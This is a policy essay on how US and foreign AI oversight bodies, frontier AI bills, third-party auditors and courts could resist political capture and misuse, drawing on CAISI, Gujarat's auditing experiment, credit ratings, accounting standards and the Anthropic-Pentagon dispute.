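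Officials described the June order as a pause, but five months later the Associated Press found that the center still wasn't publishing its research. An order with a narrower purpose would have withheld the details useful to attackers, released the rest, and set a date for review.

People also disagree about the informal reporting line. According to ABC News, some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, which would combine political and industry capture. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money, which it needs because Congress gives it only $10 million a year. Nobody has shown that an official changed a finding, but outsiders can't check while the reports are unpublished.

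### Testing models for propaganda

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House directed CAISI to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results where appropriate, an unusual task for a standards agency. That September the center reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models it used for comparison.

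There is a good case for treating this test as security work. A company outside China that builds a product on a downloaded Chinese model inherits some of the state's content rules, and would want to know that. University researchers measure the same thing. CAISI could not block a model whatever its score, so the test by itself did not suppress anyone's opinion.

Counting "inaccurate or misleading" narratives requires a government employee to decide what the accurate answer is. That is easy for a massacre the Chinese Communist Party denies and much harder for a disputed border. The Action Plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its general guide to managing AI risks. Officials thus treated false political content as a danger when it favored Beijing but stopped listing it as a risk at home. A later administration could reverse these choices and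 ask the same office to score American models for the talking points of its domestic opponents. Agencies buying chatbots under the 2025 "woke AI" order can already ask vendors for the results of political bias tests, so they could use the scores immediately.

Whether this is measurement or the start of viewpoint control depends mostly on the standard the testers apply. Anyone can check whether a model repeats a named government's published position by comparing the two texts, but checking whether a model is right about politics requires an official version of the truth. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem with a paired method that compares refusals instead of judging answers, and they found uneven treatment by American models too.

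CAISI's program would be safer if it covered several governments, including the American one, and published its questions and scoring rules, and if the law barred agencies from penalizing a domestic company over its score. The program was partly protected because the center published results and could not punish anyone, but its instructions named only one foreign party. Neither Budd nor Khanna objected to the testing itself. Khanna asked whether it would extend to disinformation, misinformation and propaganda from Chinese models, which are looser categories than the Action Plan's.

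### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work and kept publishing. The Kimi K3 assessment, which it co-wrote, came out a month after CAISI received its order. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

The British institute's independence is hardly better protected than CAISI's. Ministers created it in 2023 inside the government's technology department, without an act of Parliament, and it has no regulatory powers. The government promised in 2024 to establish it in law but does not seem to have done so. A British minister could probably order it to stop publishing as easily as American officials ordered CAISI to. It also has close ties to the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on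 AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency.

So the law does not explain the difference, but several other things might. One is money. ABC News puts CAISI's annual allocation at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer, which also counts a temporary loan to CAISI, puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's and reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff. British ministers also have less at stake because nearly all the companies the institute tests are foreign. A report that embarrasses Anthropic or Moonshot does not embarrass a domestic champion or settle a dispute inside Downing Street. The institute has not yet had to maintain its practices under a government that wants to end them.

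When British ministers changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, they reduced the risk of viewpoint control by announcing that it would not work on freedom of speech. Like the Action Plan, this was only a statement of policy, which the next minister can withdraw.

### What a statute would have prevented

Transformer argues that writing CAISI's role into law would help insulate it from political influence. Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would write that role into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act would codify the center's existing tasks, raise its funding to $20 million, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would authorize $100 million a year and let the commerce secretary choose the director, according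 to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office.

Codification alone would have prevented very little of what happened in 2026. The secretary could still have dropped Burns, and staff could still have taken calls from the White House. A statute listing the center's tasks would not have required the department to keep its agreements on a website or make its evaluations public. It would mainly have protected the center from abolition, which no one attempted, and given it a steadier budget, which might have made White House patronage less tempting.

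More specific duties would have mattered more. A law could require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days and send sensitive details to congressional committees in a classified annex. Officials who wanted to withhold a summary would have to sign a written order and send it to the same committees. The law could also require any department that blocks a model to publish the government's own test findings. The Commerce Department could still have taken Fable offline, but it would have had to publish its own evaluators' assessment as well. *Trump v. Slaughter* is little obstacle to such duties, because they concern what an office must do, not whom the president may fire.

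### Four bills

By December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, and Anthropic had circulated a fourth. None is law, and for now frontier AI companies operate mainly under voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three congressional bills. Trahan's FRONTIER Act revises a bill she and Obernolte introduced in July, although he has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

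The table draws on that comparison, the sponsors' statements, the FRONTIER Act's July text, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A dash means that these sources do not describe the feature.

| Bill | Who heads the regulator | Blocking power | Courts | Publication | State laws | Bar on viewpoint-based use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
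| FRONTIER Act | A new Commerce office; in July, under an official the secretary appoints | Yes; in July, for an imminent catastrophic risk | — | Developers publish safety frameworks (July) | Stronger ones survive | None mentioned |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in Commerce | No release without approval | — | — | Stronger ones survive | None mentioned |
| SAFE AI Act draft | A regulator in Commerce, with CAISI setting some requirements | The secretary can block a release and issue emergency halts | Sponsors promise due process | Incident reports and more transparency from companies | Stronger ones survive | None mentioned |
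| Anthropic's draft | Commerce, which registers evaluators | Only for an imminent risk of a major disaster | The government must convince a court | Evaluators report serious findings to Commerce | Overrides some | None mentioned |

All four put the power in the Commerce Department, whose secretary serves at the president's pleasure. Under the July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the secretary alone would appoint the under secretary who runs the new office, without a Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes how little the bill does to build that office. CAISI's experience suggests that officials can weaken an office more easily when the law specifies little about it.

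None of the bills appears to forbid officials from taking action over a model's opinions, so the definition of risk has to prevent it. The July FRONTIER Act nearly copies the narrow definition in California's SB 53. Anthropic's draft uses the same thresholds for casualties and damage and limits the causes to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. Neither definition would give an official grounds to punish satire.

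The July text also leaves room for discretion in licensing outside auditors. They would need a federal licence, which depends partly on whether their methods keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines that level as one where a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its risk. Benefits are harder to measure than deaths, so a hostile under secretary could decide that a critic's chatbot has few. The provision on which companies the strictest rules cover is better designed. The under secretary may raise the thresholds for coverage but may not lower them, so an official could not extend the rules to a small developer like Larch. The official could still raise a threshold to exempt a large, friendly company, but only with a published reason and at least 180 days' notice.

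The bills differ most in what happens when officials do nothing. Under MONITOR, the model stays blocked, which is how a hostile director could have cut off Larch's money. Under the other three, the model can be released unless officials decide to stop it, and others can challenge that decision. By the opponent's-hands test, MONITOR looks like the most dangerous of the four. But Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. In 2026 the administration took Anthropic's models offline and delayed, then approved, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, all without an AI licensing law. Compared with that practice, a licence with written criteria and a deadline would limit officials' power, but a licence without a deadline would mostly make the practice permanent.

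Anthropic's draft has the strongest protection against politicized blocking. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the government could stop a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Both are right about the same provision. A court that requires proof of imminent catastrophe will reject politically motivated attempts to block a model, but it may also reject well-founded safety concerns when the evidence is incomplete.

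Anthropic benefits from the provision because it makes regulation lighter. It also protects the company, which the administration had already subjected to export controls and declared a supply chain risk. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft reflects policies the company had advocated openly since June. A safeguard can be good even if a company benefits from it, but the company's interest is a reason to ask whether a less restrictive version exists. A law could let an emergency order take effect at once and lapse after two weeks unless a judge confirms it. Officials could then act on incomplete evidence, and the harm from an abusive order would last days instead of months.

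The SAFE AI Act gives officials the most power. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. CAISI could require companies to set and respect limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest of the three congressional bills, and it best addresses the problem that regulators know less than the companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

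Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to share its outlook. American bank supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks, and David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, found in a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the examiners had deferred too much to the bankers. Rotating evaluators between companies would help. The growth limits carry the opposite risk, because an official could set a tight limit for one company and a loose one for its rival. The draft delays most of its measures for 18 months but gives the secretary the emergency power almost immediately, so the power most open to abuse would operate during that time without the evaluators who are supposed to inform it.

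### Dividing power among governments

More than one government can oversee AI. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). While CAISI was not publishing, Britain still was, and developers still had to report critical safety incidents to California. A president can dismiss every commissioner in Washington, but that would not affect California's reporting requirement or Britain's publications.

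Whether dividing oversight this way protects the public depends on the kind of misuse. Suppose four governments oversee the same company, and the official in charge of each independently has a 20% chance of being someone who would misuse the power. If the misuse is leniency or silence, the public loses its protection only when all four officials fail, a chance of 0.2⁴, or about 0.2%. If the misuse is blocking a critic's model, one bad official is enough, and the chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. With a single regulator, both figures would be 20%. Real governments are less independent, since one party often holds Washington and many states at once, which moves both figures back toward 20%.

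This is a reason to give many governments the powers to test, collect reports and publish, but only a few the power to block. The July FRONTIER Act did roughly the opposite by giving the federal government the blocking power and stopping states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the powers safest to duplicate. It partly made up for this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports made under it. An attorney general with a report can press a company about a danger that federal officials ignore, but one like Missouri's Andrew Bailey, who demanded records over a ranking of presidents, might use the same report to harass a company.

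The argument for a single federal rulebook rests on cost and on democratic control. Conflicting thresholds create paperwork. For example, a company that earned $60 million over three years and spent $1 billion on AI would count as a large developer under the July FRONTIER Act, but it would fall far below the $500 million in annual revenue that triggers California's heaviest duties. Contradictory rules about what a model may say are worse, because a company that sells one model everywhere may apply the strictest rule to all its users. Large states also end up governing people who cannot vote there. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

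Opinion in Congress moved away from overriding state AI laws during 2026. The Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework so far but harmful overall because of the suspension. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. None of the three congressional bills from December would override a stronger state law. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". This approach keeps the states as a check on federal leniency but does nothing about a state that is too harsh.

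The federal government can also weaken the states' role without passing a law. In 2026, Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill. It died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter calling it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Legislators may simply have found the criticism persuasive, and Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator.

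Foreign evaluators are harder for Washington to silence, but they depend on access. Britain's institute tests American models because the companies allow it, and new export controls could cut it off. Foreign regulators also have their own political aims. A British report that a chatbot helps with cyberattacks would benefit American users, but applying China's rules about which protests the chatbot may discuss would not. As with the states, it is safer to rely on other countries for evidence about a model than for decisions about what it may say.

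## External auditors and industry-funded regulators

An external auditor, a body outside both the company and the government, could also provide evidence about a model by checking it against a standard. So could a self-regulatory body, which the industry funds and the government supervises. Presidents cannot dismiss a private auditor as they can an FTC commissioner, but in most auditing markets the company under examination pays the auditor.

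If the Model Safety Office stops testing models and accepts auditors' reports instead, someone still has to write the standard, pick each company's auditor, pay for the work, receive the report and penalize failures. If Meridian writes the standard, it can require only what it already does. If Meridian picks and pays the auditor, it can replace one who finds a problem. If Meridian alone receives the report, the office can't act on what the auditor found. Politicians can also interfere at each step, for example by having a hostile auditor assigned to Larch.

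### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pick and pay an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Under a 1996 court order, highly polluting plants had to choose and directly pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for false reports. Despite these safeguards, plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 (roughly $800), so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

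Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these incentives. They took all 473 plants that needed such audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly moved about half to a new system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
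- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also re-checked some plants still under the old system, without telling the plants' auditors. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the re-checks were above it. The auditors had reported 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, they had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

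The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change. About six months after the last audits, average emissions at plants under the new system were moderately lower than at the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. These included cutting off water or electricity, which had happened to about a tenth of the plants at least once in the year before the study.

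The experiment tested all four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher fee without reporting more accurately, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win them clients. The system did not end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of their particle readings in the suspicious band, compared with 14% of re-checks. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the study did not test whether a levy on the plants would work as well.

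Because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, a regulator could re-check every audit instead of one in five. Randomly assigning auditors would be less effective, because the few who are qualified know the companies well. The larger difference is that pollution has a legal limit and an agreed way to measure it. If two evaluators get different results from the same AI model, one may be lying, or the test may be unreliable. Re-checks would therefore work best on narrow claims, such as whether a model's safeguards stop a fixed set of attacks.

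### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when companies pay their own examiners. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bonds backed by home loans paid agencies such as Moody's to grade them, and could take their business to the agency that offered the best grade. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that grade that year.

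Payment was not the only cause, since many investors with their own money at risk also assumed that house prices would not fall nationwide. But two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite point to the agencies' incentives. In one, an agency's internal monitoring staff judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than colleagues on the business side, and the gap between the two groups' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency probably had more business at stake.

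In May 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities, much as the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors. The final law replaced this with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, never adopted the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

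### How accounting separated its standards from industry

Accounting reformed a different step, the writing of the standard. Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, proposes accounting as the model for AI in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. He argues that after *Trump v. Slaughter* any federal AI regulator would answer to the president. AI companies already publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test some models before release, but in his view they lack an independent written standard and auditors who check each company against it.

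Professional accounting bodies founded an international standards committee in London in 1973, and for about 25 years it was, in Gadinis's word, a "club". Then the SEC refused to recognize its rules unless it changed. In 2001 reformers separated the board that writes the standards from the industry that paid for it. Members had to work full-time and cut their ties to accounting firms, and a foundation outside their control paid their salaries. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators that includes the SEC and the European Commission has been able to veto the appointment of the foundation's trustees, who appoint the board, but it has no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require these standards. The United States has its own similar body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Since 2002 a compulsory fee on listed companies has paid for most of its work,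 so a company cannot stop paying because it dislikes a standard.

Auditors can depend on the companies they audit even when an independent body sets the accounting standards. The United States already had such a body, FASB, when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Congress responded by creating another private body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers, inspects and fines audit firms. Its inspections resemble the Gujarat re-checks, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

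Gadinis also describes the EU's AI Act as a near copy of the internal systems that companies had already built, and treats this as a good sign. It could equally be an example of the problem Dickinson described, in which officials who know less than the companies adopt rules that resemble existing practice. An AI standards board would need members who can tell a sound practice from a merely common one, and most people with that knowledge work or have worked for the companies.

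### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for US firms that sell securities, examines the firms, and can fine them or bar individual brokers from the industry. The firms fund FINRA, and the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals. Governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it on FINRA's board. Because FINRA is private, it can pay its staff more than a government agency can, and Congress does not set its budget.

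In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Companies would share new models with it up to 30 days before release, and it would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities. Models would be classed as "frontier" based on a set of benchmarks, so most start-ups and universities would be exempt. According to Fortune (2026), the leading AI companies would fund the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests were shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them "to be deployed in the US market", as SiliconANGLE quotes Hassabis.

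Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for a FINRA-style regulator. The body would answer to the SEC, though Gadinis wrote in September that the Treasury wanted it to report to a Treasury official. According to a summary of the Bloomberg report by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the tests, the funding and the SEC's exact role were undecided, and the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX had praised Hassabis's plan. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency modeled on the aviation regulator that could block releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

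A compulsory test is the kind of entry control that Stigler thought industries wanted. The companies that fund the body could influence both the benchmarks that decide who is covered and the tests newcomers must pass. Praise from rival chief executives is a good reason to look closely at who writes the tests, though it does not prove capture, since they may also be tired of unpredictable government orders. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) uses the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

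The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, has published the most detailed examination of the plan. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a FINRA-style body could work but list five unresolved questions. Nguyen was chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST.

- Independence: Industry funding recalls the credit ratings that banks paid for. Even a majority of outside governors may not be enough, because their own interests can shift over time.
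- National security: The body would produce findings that are themselves secrets, and its early access to every frontier model would make it a prime target for spies. Too much secrecy could turn it into a branch of the intelligence services.
- Legitimacy: Allies may not accept standards from an American body that American companies fund. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
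- Access and talent: Companies now decide, release by release, what outside evaluators may see, and most people able to test frontier models work in the private sector.
- Measurement: Models outgrow the benchmarks, and a certificate goes out of date when a company changes the system.

Nguyen and colleagues would separate three jobs from the start, in both structure and funding: defining "safe" and "tested", providing shared testing tools, and evaluation. The body that sets the definitions should take no money from AI companies. Industry money should pay for the shared tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. This separation would stop a company from influencing the definition of safety through its contributions, but the standard-setter would still need funding. Government money would expose it to the politicians who control the budget, as CAISI's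 small allocation shows.

A compulsory fee like FASB's is the obvious compromise, though it would break the rule against company money. It would also work less well in AI. Thousands of listed companies pay for FASB, so no single company matters much to its budget, but if only six AI companies paid, one of them might provide a fifth or more of the total. The law would have to fix the amount by formula for several years and require a reserve in case a large payer left the market or sued.

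### Where AI auditing stands

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Accord had no dates until the government published the companies' deadlines in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

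The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and the standards will be the companies' own. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the five commitments mentions publishing their findings. The Accord is still better than having no outside check, because an auditor working inside a company may notice a serious problem, and the board will be responsible for responding to it.

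California has passed two laws that regulate the auditors instead of the companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. Senate Bill 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), tells a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the payment must not depend on the result. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may assess whether a company's internal controls meet state law. (Gadinis wrote that California had already "registered the inspectors", but the registry may be more than two years away.)

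Both laws became weaker in the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify models, and gave certified developers a legal presumption of reasonable care in injury lawsuits. That would have made certificates very valuable and given developers more incentive to find a lenient certifier. The same version required certifiers to address "malign persuasion", which could have covered political speech. Later drafts replaced the Attorney General with a state commission. The software trade association BSA welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed the commission and confirmed that audits are optional. The final law only makes an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit.

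AB 1405 also lost a 12-month ban on auditors taking jobs with companies they had audited. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft included the ban, but the final version bars auditors only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. A case in accounting shows why the longer ban matters. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because people it had hired from the accounting oversight board had brought it confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect.

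In July, Illinois enacted the first US state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to MLex (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic backed that law and both California laws.

The table compares who controls each step in these systems.

| | Writes the standard | Picks the examiner | Pays | Sees the report | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Government | The plant | The plant | Plant and regulator | Regulator |
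| Gujarat, experiment | Government | Random draw | Research fund | Plant and regulator | Regulator |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The agency | The bond's issuer | The issuer | The public | Almost nobody |
| US company accounts | FASB | The company's directors | The company | Investors | SEC, and the oversight board for auditors |
| FINRA | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA uses its own staff | Member firms | FINRA | FINRA, with appeal to the SEC |
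| White House Accord | The company | The company | The company | Not specified | Nobody directly |
| California's two laws | The auditor, under state criteria | The company | The company | The company | The state, but only the auditor |

The new AI auditing systems let companies pick and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's old system did. California's ban on payment by result is sensible, but a company can still hire a different auditor the next year. Gujarat's plants got false reports despite stricter limits on how long an auditor could stay. Allowing market rates does not prevent this either, since the market rate in Gujarat was below the cost of doing the work.

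A few evaluators already test frontier models without payment from the companies. METR, a nonprofit, says it does not charge AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Gadinis reports that METR spent a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at four companies at once. Gadinis also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and published the result. Both evaluators still depend on the companies for access, which a company can refuse next time. A legal right of access would remove that pressure without giving officials any control over the findings.

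### Who could lean on the auditors

Moving oversight to private bodies makes it harder for politicians to give orders, but they can still apply pressure. The Accord's deadlines came out of a meeting with a government task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, led the FTC when it investigated NewsGuard, a private evaluator whose judgments officials disliked. A company that wants federal contracts would hesitate to hire an auditor the task force distrusts, so officials could put pressure on an auditor without contacting it. The FTC could also enforce the voluntary pledges selectively, because it can treat a broken public promise as deception.

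Accounting's private bodies have faced pressure from both parties. The SEC appoints the members of the accounting oversight board. It removed the board's chair in 2021, under President Biden, and asked the next one to resign in 2025, under President Trump. FINRA has more protection because the SEC does not appoint its governors and can remove them only for stated misconduct. But the SEC can reject FINRA's rules and overturn its penalties, and after *Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss the SEC's commissioners at will. A FINRA for AI would therefore be one step further from the White House than CAISI, but the White House could still influence it.

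Congress has also pressured FASB without using legal power. In 1994 FASB planned to make companies count employee stock options as an expense, which would have reduced technology companies' reported profits. After heavy lobbying, the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge FASB to stop. FASB settled for a note in the accounts and did not require the expense until 2004. In March 2009 members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chair to relax the rules for valuing banks' troubled assets, and the board did so within three weeks. In both cases an industry got its way through politicians, as Stigler's model predicts, and FASB's private status did not prevent it.

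In California, the agency that designates verifiers is part of the governor's administration. State law requires it to have procedures for suspending a verifier whose conduct "reasonably calls into question" its integrity or competence. A hostile governor could use these procedures to threaten a verifier that had cleared a critic's model or failed an ally's. The agency has not yet written the procedures, so it could still require written reasons, a deadline and an appeal to someone outside the administration.

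Random assignment, which kept plants in the Gujarat study from choosing lenient auditors, would also stop a minister from choosing a harsh one for Larch. It works only if nobody can tamper with the draw or the list of eligible auditors. Officials can easily protect the draw by holding it in public. The list is harder to protect, because anyone who can remove an auditor from it can influence every later draw.

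## What courts can and cannot stop

An auditor removed from a state's list can go to court, and so can a developer whose model a regulator blocks. In judicial review, judges decide whether an official acted lawfully, not whether the decision was wise. Anthropic took its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon to two American courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

### The steps

A challenge to a federal decision in the United States usually goes through six stages.

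1. The person suing must have standing, which the plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not show. Some statutes also set a deadline or name the only court that may hear the case.
2. The agency files its record, meaning the documents it had when it decided. Judges mostly assess the reasons officials gave at the time, so a better reason that lawyers think of later does not count.
3. The challenger argues one or more legal grounds, described below.
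4. The challenger can ask for interim relief, which suspends the decision during the case. Judges consider who is likely to win, whether waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair, and what suspension would cost the other side and the public.
5. In the final order, the court can uphold the decision, cancel it, or send it back to the agency to do properly. It can also forbid officials to repeat it.
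6. The loser can appeal to a panel of three judges, then ask the full appeals court to rehear the case, and finally ask the Supreme Court.

Four grounds matter most in a court case about misused oversight. The first is retaliation, where an official punished someone for protected speech. The second is a due process violation, where the government took away a legal right without fair notice and a chance to answer. The third is lack of statutory authority, where the law does not permit what the official did. The fourth is arbitrary decision-making, where the official ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that the evidence contradicts.

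### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the facts. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

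On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

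On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, section 3252, which dates from 2010, and a 2018 act. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts because a company that receives notice under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

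| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 (2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
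| Notice to the company | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Actions under review | The designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The exclusion under the 2018 act |

### Lin's reasons for ruling against the government

Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, so the government had to prove that it would have punished the company anyway. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. Michael blamed the rising risk partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret security clearance. Government lawyers also argued that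 Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company.

On due process, she found that Anthropic had lost its good name and its right to compete for federal work without any chance to object. Hearing from the company first could have corrected a mistake. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but uncontradicted evidence showed that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government dropped that argument during the case.

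The statute did not support the Pentagon's action either. Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure was available, but he did not say which ones he had considered. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude instead.

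Lin also found the designation arbitrary because the reasons seemed to have come after the decision. Hegseth announced the decision on a Friday, but Michael's memorandum was dated the following Monday. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth's ban on contractors was the easiest part to strike down, because the government conceded that no statute authorized it.

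### The D.C. Circuit's reasons for upholding the exclusion

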